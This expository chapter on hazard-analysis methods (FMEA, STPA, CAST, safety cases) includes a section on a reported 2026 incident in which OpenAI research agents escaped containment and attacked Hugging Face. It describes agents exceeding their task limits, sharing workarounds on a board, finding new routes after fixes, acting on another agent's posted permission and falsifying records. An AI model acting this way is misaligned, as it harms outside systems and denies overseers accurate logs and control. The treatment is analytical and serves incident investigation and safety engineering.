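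The outside team spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited the team back twice, partly because the team had pointed out gaps in the data. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The data was also missing some of the activity of the agents under investigation. The team's scope excluded the events in training, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs, and checking the claims in OpenAI's report.

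OpenAI also took part in the editing. It could remove any non-public information and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues took no fee and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that, while drafting, they weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. A government investigator with legal powers would have less reason to consider that risk.

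### Four explanations of one incident

| Explanation | Cause | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Failed component | The models malfunctioned | Retrain or withdraw them |
| Aligned gaps | Several unusual conditions coincided | Add independent barriers |
| Normal accident | The system's complexity made some accident inevitable | Simplify it, or prepare for accidents |
| Inadequate control | Nobody enforced limits on agents whose behaviour was changing | Repair feedback, authority and training |

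OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the attack to the AI system's "malfunction". The agents departed from what their developers intended, but they did things that training had rewarded, so it is as hard to say that the model failed as it was in the case of the classifier and the patient with a heart pump. An investigator who looks no further than the malfunction will retrain the model and may never ask why the warning in May led to no action.

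OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages that led other agents astray. This explanation follows the Swiss cheese model, in which holes happen to line up, but here the holes were connected. A persistent agent will keep exploring if its task is impossible, and the longer the agents could work, the more likely they were to find the board and use it. The combination was also not very rare, since agents had been using a board to get past limits in May and again in June.

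*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) compares the incident involving OpenAI's agents with the Morris worm, a student's experiment that spread to about 10 percent of the machines on the internet in 1988 and led to the founding of a national response team. The essay argues that such accidents are inevitable and that society should treat them as a gift when their causes can be understood. The comparison is a good argument for setting up response teams before accidents happen.

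Complex interactions alone don't make this accident inevitable. A normal accident also needs tight coupling, which the essay doesn't examine. The interactions were certainly complex, but staff had 46 days to respond after the first internet access, 14 after the alert on 27 June and six after they found the compromised service. The system became tightly coupled only near the end, when hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours. Perrow could also object, as he does about Chernobyl, that people had made large, avoidable mistakes. In fairness to the essay, it appeared nine days before the reports that described the missed warnings.

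Inadequate control explains the most evidence, including the decision to restart and the rewards used in training. This is partly because STAMP defines control very broadly. The explanation is useful because it identifies particular decisions that somebody can change. It is least certain at the top of the control structure, where no outsider has examined who knew what.

### An ordinary cause or a new kind?

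None of the four explanations settles how to classify the agents themselves. The agents repeatedly found ways around constraints that people had set, and specialists disagree about whether accident models already cover this behavior.

The best argument that existing accident models cover these agents is that people have always found ways round constraints too. Workers tie back machine guards to meet a quota, and a nurse silences her handset after nine false alerts. STAMP already allows for controllers with their own goals, including an agent whose goal conflicts with a safety constraint. People also made the decisions that brought out the agents' behaviour. They set tasks that no model had solved, rewarded results without checking methods, shared one service and restarted the test. In a later experiment that supports this view, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software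 from its products and found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. On this view, calling the agents "rogue" repeats the old mistake of blaming the pilot and ending the inquiry there.

Researchers in AI alignment, who study whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, can reply that AI agents search for ways past a barrier, unlike ordinary causes of accidents such as water leaking through a cracked pipe. After OpenAI closed the known routes on 5 July, agents found different ones within days. The chance that a barrier fails therefore depends on how hard an agent tries to get past it, so it can't be treated as a fixed property of the barrier.

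Suppose, for illustration, that each of three barriers stops 99 attempts in 100. If an attempt has to get past all three at once by luck, one in a million will succeed on average. If agents can instead look for one gap at a time and share what they find, they need about 100 attempts for each barrier, or 300 in all.

Workers who bend rules are also few compared with agents, and they can be hurt or dismissed. Some agents falsified the records that an investigator would use. Because the tendency to bend rules came at least partly from training, it is present wherever developers use the model. A better sandbox at OpenAI doesn't protect other companies whose systems such a model can reach.

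This dispute is partly about a factual question, how much of the behaviour would remain in other conditions. The hundredfold drop favours the systems-safety side, but it comes from OpenAI's own preliminary tests. If the drop applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain, and one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds. We would learn more from an experiment that gave the same models only solvable tasks or removed the board.

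The decisions that let the behaviour develop were of a familiar kind, which CAST handles well. But the agents' response to repairs is unusual enough to change how an investigator should use the method. Each recommendation needs a test in which capable agents try to get round it, because replaying the original accident shows only that it can't happen the same way again. The investigator should also check the agents' logs against records the agents could not have altered.

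### What investigators need

On 28 July, the day before its staff first arrived at OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. Companies would log every case in which agents acted against their users' or developers' intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such incidents in agents from several major developers.

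Under the proposal, investigators would get complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct events. They would also be able to run the models again under different conditions, whereas plane-crash investigators can't repeat a flight with the same pilot. By changing one condition at a time, they could find out whether the agents would have behaved as badly with easier tasks, or worse with more access. Running the models can conflict with containing them. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July and moved copies into restricted storage, so anyone who wants to reproduce its behaviour needs the weights and a much safer place to run them.

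Access to training data would let investigators search for earlier examples of the behaviour and see when it began. METR also suggests retraining the model without parts of the data to measure what those parts contributed. Investigators can interview staff to learn what an agent's transcripts cannot show, such as why the on-call staff thought the run could continue on 27 June.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Its proposal is about the models' "motives" and where those motives came from. On its own, this would complete the third step of CAST thoroughly for only one controller, and an investigator would still have to study the managers in the same depth.

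Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. The NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash, can subpoena records and publishes its own conclusions, while the outside team at OpenAI depended on an invitation. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong praised the team but criticised OpenAI for its terms. The reader wanted companies to grant investigators NTSB-level access and editorial independence and, failing that, suggested a law requiring investigations of incidents above a set level of severity. Such a law would remove investigators' fear that a harsh report will end their future access, but it would need rules protecting details of security flaws, which companies have legitimate reasons to keep private.

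### Reporting incidents

An investigation can begin only if somebody learns of the incident. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes two ways this happens. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others, which can include lessons from events too small to report.

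On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. The official term is "SI control incident", because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

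By these definitions, the agents' internet access in May would probably have counted as a control incident, because the agents had broken a limit on their task. The definitions do not require harm to anyone outside OpenAI. A company that applied them would therefore have had something to report more than six weeks before the breach.

The word "uninstructed" will sometimes be hard to apply. The agencies exclude actions that an adversary directed, for instance through instructions hidden in a web page. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted permission. If the second agent counts as an adversary, the first one acted on instructions. But no one outside the group gave the agents such instructions, so it makes more sense to apply the definition to the group.

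The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists further recommendations. Operators should keep the model weights and environments that an investigation needs, work with independent auditors, and share details of incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. Operators should start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. This safeguard depends on what those leaders know; when OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, for example, the leaders of its response did not know the most important fact.

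Reporting may not stay voluntary. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, a Turkish news report, describes a White House order of 10 October requiring companies to report out-of-control agents to federal authorities immediately. However, a single news report is weak evidence for such a major claim.

NIST has also reported on the May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says the institute plans to update its main guidance on incident response, possibly with a separate part for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants said that incidents can be hard to reproduce because an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions. Investigators may have to run a model many times and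 report how often the behaviour returns, since a single run without it proves very little.

A reporting form can also build in an accident model. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from 2025, called for the "chain of events" behind a serious incident and a "root cause analysis". A company that answers literally will describe a series of events, each causing the next, as in the domino model. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, dates the Hugging Face incident to 11 July, and its editors' chronology starts in early July, after the warnings of May and June. A better form would also cover when staff first saw the behaviour, whom they told, and what those people decided.

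## Choosing a method and judging the result

The hospital may have two or three people and a few weeks for a hazard analysis, so it can't use every method. The evidence on which method works best is thin. Researchers have asked practitioners for their opinions, tried STPA on a handful of AI systems and counted what language models produce when they do the analysis. In the five AI studies below, nobody counted the hazards that a method missed.

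### What practitioners thought of FMEA and STPA

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people whose jobs at six companies involve the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then asked for first impressions.

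The participants agreed that either method would give their work more structure. They knew FMEA better, but noticed that it offers no systematic way to think about how people will use a system. Many liked that STPA starts with what people could lose, though they expected it to require more training and more cooperation between teams. With both methods, they found it hard to decide where a system ends. They also doubted that either would work for a general-purpose model, because the analyst doesn't know what people will use it for.

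The interviews can't show which method finds more hazards. The participants gave opinions about a five-minute description, had no expertise in safety engineering, and didn't carry out an analysis. They also ran out of time before they could properly discuss STPA's last step, writing loss scenarios, which at the hospital revealed that blocking repeat alerts could delay treatment.

They are better evidence of whether companies will use the methods. One research scientist expected product teams to resist work that didn't count toward their performance ratings. Others wanted to see concrete results from STPA before trying it. Rismani and colleagues also cite Martelaro and colleagues, who concluded from eight interviews that existing hazard analysis tools can't readily support machine-learning systems.

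### STPA on AI systems

*From Silos to Systems*, by Rismani and colleagues, presents full analyses of a sepsis alert, an automatic insulin pump and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author drew three control diagrams for each system and checked the findings against published research and with people who knew the systems. Some of the unsafe actions identified were malfunctions, and others were poor design decisions or misuse. Others came from poor coordination, such as developers receiving the wrong safety requirements or having no time to meet them before a launch. An FMEA of the model alone would probably miss these coordination problems.

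Rismani and colleagues conclude that STPA's steps apply to AI systems with few changes. The three cases show that an analyst can complete the method, but the same person led all three, and nobody analysed the systems with a second method or compared the results with later accidents. Rismani and colleagues also note that STPA describes every relationship as control or feedback, so it captures joint decisions and social influence poorly. For example, a nurse might hesitate to call the response team because a senior doctor once mocked her for a false alarm, and the hospital's control structure has no arrow to represent that influence.

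In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety argument. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside the company that developed it, and the hazard is that the agent sends confidential code to outsiders. Mylius found organisational causes, such as security staff who lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when research managers object. Other causes were human errors of judgement, software bugs and missing feedback about whether a command had worked.

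Mylius listed 18 hazards but followed only one, and wrote scenarios for only four unsafe control actions. The analysis left out everything that happens before deployment. All six of its losses fall on the company, although Mylius says a full analysis might add others, such as harm to national security. These limits are reasonable for a demonstration, but they make it unclear how much the method would have missed in a full analysis.

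Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. The comparison gives STPA an advantage because the researchers who wrote the sketch had not tried to make it exhaustive. Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

### STPA against older methods

Leveson and Thomas make the main claim from other industries, mentioned earlier, that STPA found more than older methods in every comparison. But counts of findings are hard to interpret. One FMEA row, such as "low score for a deteriorating patient", may become five loss scenarios in STPA without revealing any new danger. The teams may also differ in skill or time available.

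A fair trial would give equally experienced teams the same documents and the same number of hours, and assign the methods at random. Engineers who didn't know which method had produced each finding would then judge how serious it was. They would also have to count what FMEA found and STPA missed.

Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot is encouraging because it dealt with a real service. However, the estimate was made in hindsight, and one of the report's two authors is Thomas, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. The pilot also doesn't show what the engineers would have found in the same hours with an FMEA.

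Mylius recommends that AI companies run a similar pilot, in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat, record the cost and compare their findings with the company's existing list of risks. Mylius would measure success by the new scenarios STPA adds. The company should also count the listed risks that STPA missed.

### Language models as analysts

STPA takes a lot of time and expertise, so researchers have tried using language models for some of the work. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With its help they listed 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

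Reviewing the hazards takes longer, since a person spending one minute on each would need over 19 hours to read 1,159. Merging hazards also has risks. One of the 50 hazards is that the system recommends trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions", which combines damage to plants with danger to hikers. Hong and colleagues then designed remedies for three other hazards: weak personalisation, no monitoring dashboard, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They did not pursue the trail hazard, which could kill somebody, though the example was only meant as an illustration.

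Working through the unsafe control actions improved one design. It showed that the planned dashboard would be useless if nobody had to look at it, so Hong and colleagues proposed automatic alerts and monthly check-ins with the operator. But no safety engineer analysed the chatbot separately, so nobody knows which hazards the list is missing.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that gives the language model less freedom, described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* Ordinary software creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why the combination doesn't apply, so it can't skip any. But the model also draws up the control structure, so it can still leave out a controller, just as the hospital's analyst left out the person who allocates intensive-care beds.

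Tetteh and colleagues ran the tool with five models on a car's emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The average number of unsafe control actions it listed per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. Repeated runs of the same model usually gave similar numbers, so most of the difference came from the choice of model. The longer list may contain more real dangers or just more repetition, but no expert read both lists to find out.

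They then treated the tool itself as a system that could cause harm. For example, it might cite a safety standard that doesn't exist or keep no record of which model wrote which finding. They used hazards like these to derive eight rules for running such a tool, including logging every call to a model. To test the rules, they had models analyse the tool, then used a keyword search to check whether the analyses mentioned each rule's subject. Two strong models together covered all eight, while two weaker ones covered three.

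This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the models had the eight rules in their instructions. In the runs without any rules, which are better evidence, the weaker pair covered an average of 4.7 of the eight, so a model can find many of these hazards from the tool's description alone. But the score also depends on the description's length. When Tetteh and colleagues expanded it from 227 to 490 words without adding any components, the weaker pair's score rose from three to eight. An earlier experiment had suggested that fuller instructions improve coverage, but they report that the effect disappeared when they repeated it under fixed settings.

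Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that no practising safety engineers have scored the tool's analyses, and call this the most important validation still missing. Until engineers have done this, the hospital could use a language model for the tedious work of checking its 11 commands against the four types of unsafe action. The analysts should list the controllers on the ward themselves, and should write their own list of unsafe actions before seeing the model's, so that its suggestions don't limit what they consider. They also need time for the review, since 183 unsafe control actions at five minutes each would take about 15 hours.

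### Why it is hard to tell whether an analysis worked

Nobody has a complete list of the hospital alert's hazards to check the analysis against, so an analyst who found 40 can't say whether that is most of them.

One way to estimate the number missed is to have two teams work separately. The National Academies report recommends something similar for safety requirements, and treats good agreement between independent teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. If the first team finds *a* causes, the second finds *b*, and *c* causes are on both lists, an estimate of the total is:

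*total = a × b / c*

Suppose the first team finds 30 causes of late treatment and the second finds 24, with 18 in common. The first team found 18 of the second team's 24, or 75 percent. If its 30 causes are also 75 percent of all the causes, there are 40 in total. The teams found 36 different causes between them, so about four are still missing.

This works only if the teams' omissions are independent. If both teams relied on the vendor's manual, they would tend to find the same causes and miss the same ones. With 22 causes in common, the estimate would be about 33 and the teams would have found 32, so they would seem to have found nearly every cause only because they had used the same manual. Forming one team mainly from nurses and the other mainly from engineers is safer, because any error is then more likely to make the estimate too high.

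The hospital can also hold back last year's incident reports from the analysts and check afterwards whether the analysis covers their causes. This is a good test for familiar dangers, but it can't show whether the analysts missed a kind of accident that has never happened.

Two analysts can also produce different lists without either making a mistake. One may count unnecessary tests as a loss while the other doesn't, and Rismani and colleagues point out that the analyst's values affect the results of STPA.

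Judging a method by its accident record takes too long, because a prevented accident leaves no trace. Suppose an analysis cuts a hospital's yearly chance of a serious accident from 2 to 1 percent. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a one-year trial would need about 2,300 hospitals with the analysis and 2,300 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A year without an accident at a single hospital is therefore almost no evidence about whether its method works.

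### Choosing by the question

With so little evidence about results, it makes sense to choose a method by the question the analyst needs to answer. The effort estimates in the table are rough and assume a system the size of the hospital alert.

| Method | Question | Stage | Data needed | Best fit | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | How can each part fail, and what follows? | From design onward | List of parts; failure logs if they exist | Linear, loosely coupled | Days |
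| Fault tree | Which combinations of failures cause this event? | Detailed design; in use | Known causes; measured rates | Linear, tightly coupled | Days, plus time to measure rates |
| Bow-tie | Which barriers surround this event, and what do they share? | Before release; in use | List of barriers and what each depends on | Tightly coupled, with known barriers | One or two days |
| STPA | Which commands could be unsafe even if every part works? | From first concept onward | Who controls what, and with what feedback | Complex, tightly coupled | Weeks |
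| FRAM | How can ordinary variations in work combine? | In use | Observation of real shifts | Complex, loosely coupled | Weeks |
| AcciMap | Which decisions contributed, from government down? | After an accident | Reports and interviews | Any | Days to weeks |
| CAST | Why did the controls fail, and why did each decision make sense? | After an accident | Logs, documents, access to staff | Complex, at any coupling | Weeks to months |

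Access often determines which method an analyst can use. A vendor that can't send anyone to watch a night shift can't do a useful FRAM analysis, and an outside researcher who can't interview staff may have to settle for an AcciMap. The column on fit is only a guide. For example, the hospital's night shift is tightly coupled, but a FRAM analysis still showed the effect of late medicines.

### Two combinations for the hospital alert

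Before the hospital switches on the alert, it could combine STPA, FMEA and a fault tree. Two analysts would apply STPA to H-1 (late treatment) and H-3 (a busy response team), with help from a night nurse and one of the vendor's engineers. Meanwhile, a technician would do an FMEA of the monitors, network and handsets, which have failure records. They would then put the main causes into a fault tree for late treatment and measure what they can during the silent trial month described earlier.

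The fault tree also helps to rank the problems STPA found. Suppose that 2 percent of deteriorating patients (an invented figure) start to deteriorate within an hour after a nurse dismisses an alert. With 20 deteriorating patients a day, the blocking rule could delay an alert for about one patient every two and a half days, which is often enough to justify fixing the rule before launch. If nurses don't see alerts during the trial month, the analysts have to estimate the real percentage by replaying records and assuming how nurses would respond.

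After a patient dies, CAST and FRAM make a better combination. The investigators can reuse the STPA control structure, as Mylius suggests, if it is up to date. While they interview staff and read logs, a colleague watches several ordinary nights, including one when the medicines arrive late, and builds the FRAM model. If, on most busy nights, nurses call the response team before examining the patient, the investigators can't treat the same behaviour on the night of the death as one nurse's lapse. They need an AcciMap as well only if there are causes outside the hospital, such as a regulator's approval of the alert.

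### Signs of a poor analysis

A manager who receives a finished analysis can check it for several warning signs:

- The diagram includes the nurse and the classifier but no managers, vendor or regulator. Such an analysis can't trace a danger to staffing or to the release of a new version.
- "Retrain the model" is the only remedy. Retraining doesn't charge a handset, free the response team or help the patients whom the next version will miss.
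- Probabilities appear without a source. The manager should ask who counted what, over how long and for which version.
- The hazards name parts, such as "classifier error", so the search began with the suspect already chosen.
- Requirements contain words such as "adequate" or "timely", which nobody can test, or don't say who must act.
- Nobody who works nights on the ward took part.
- The report gives no version number, so nobody can tell whether it describes the alert now in use.
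- The analysis led to no changes. The design may have been good already, but it is more likely that the analysts were justifying a decision that managers had already made.

Tetteh and colleagues' tool automatically checks for vague words, missing actors and doubtful citations of standards. Such checks save time, but an analysis can pass them all and still leave out the response team. Rismani and colleagues warn that people can use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design or reassure outsiders.

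### What standards and the National Academies ask for

The National Academies report distinguishes standards for a technology from standards for a single industry. IEC 61508, for example, covers electronic safety systems in general, while medical devices have their own standards, such as ISO 14971. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, deals with functional safety and AI.

The National Academies describe the usual assessment in eight steps. Engineers identify the hazards, judge their likelihood and consequences, develop safeguards and write safety requirements. They then build the system, test it against the requirements, monitor and maintain it, and document the evidence. STPA helps a great deal with identifying hazards, developing safeguards and writing requirements, but engineers need measurements or a fault tree to judge likelihood and consequences.

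For learned components, the report asks for more:

- Engineers should set and check accuracy separately for each kind of situation, with stricter targets where errors do more harm.
- The component should report how uncertain it is, and its figures should be right on average. If the classifier gives 100 patients a 30 percent risk, about 30 of them should deteriorate.
- A separate team should write its own test requirements and collect its own test data.
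- Testers should check whether the component relies on misleading patterns.

The hospital could replace its single 85 percent target with separate targets for heart-pump patients, patients with lung disease and others. Rare groups would be a problem because a ward with three heart-pump patients a year has too few to check their target. It would have to pool records with other hospitals or exclude those patients from the alert.

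The report also finds that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because training sacrifices accuracy on rare cases and nobody can guarantee consistent performance in all conditions. Some assumptions behind the tests, such as the assumption that the training data vary in all the ways that matter, can't be checked before deployment, so systems that comply with a standard still need monitoring.

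AI companies have been less systematic. According to Mylius's 2025 review, the safety frameworks of leading developers mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no structured method for finding hazards. Mylius recommends that developers publish the method they use so that outsiders can judge their claims about risk.

### From findings to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Academies give the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. Mylius shows how to build such an argument from STPA's results, with each claim resting on the one below it. For the hospital's blocking rule, one branch might read:

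1. The hospital can safely use version 12 of the alert on its general wards.
2. Patients there do not suffer lasting harm from illnesses that staff could have treated in time (L-1).
3. Deteriorating patients do not wait too long for treatment (H-1).
4. The software does not stay silent while a patient deteriorates unnoticed (UCA-1).
5. A dismissed alert does not block a later one when the patient's readings worsen (R-1).
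6. Evidence: in 200 simulated cases, the software sent a new alert every time.

Several branches support each upper claim, and the hospital needs all of them. The fourth claim is false as it stands, because the classifier misses some patients. In an honest safety case, the hospital would admit this at that point and add a branch showing that the nurses' rounds find enough of the missed patients. If the rounds catch too few, the hospital can't make the top claim.

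If 200 independent tests produce no failures, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1.5 percent (3 divided by 200). The tests must also resemble real cases. If all 200 simulated patients had a sudden drop in oxygen, the tests provide little evidence about patients whose breathing worsens slowly.

This pattern ensures only that every scenario on the list has an answer, so Mylius goes too far in arguing that it can build confidence that the safety case omits no cause of a loss. The pattern is more clearly useful for showing what to revise after a change. If the vendor retrains the classifier but leaves the blocking rule alone, the hospital can repeat the 200 tests and keep the argument for that branch, but it has to collect the evidence on missed patients again. The safety case should also list untested scenarios, so that the managers who approve the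 alert know which risks they are accepting.
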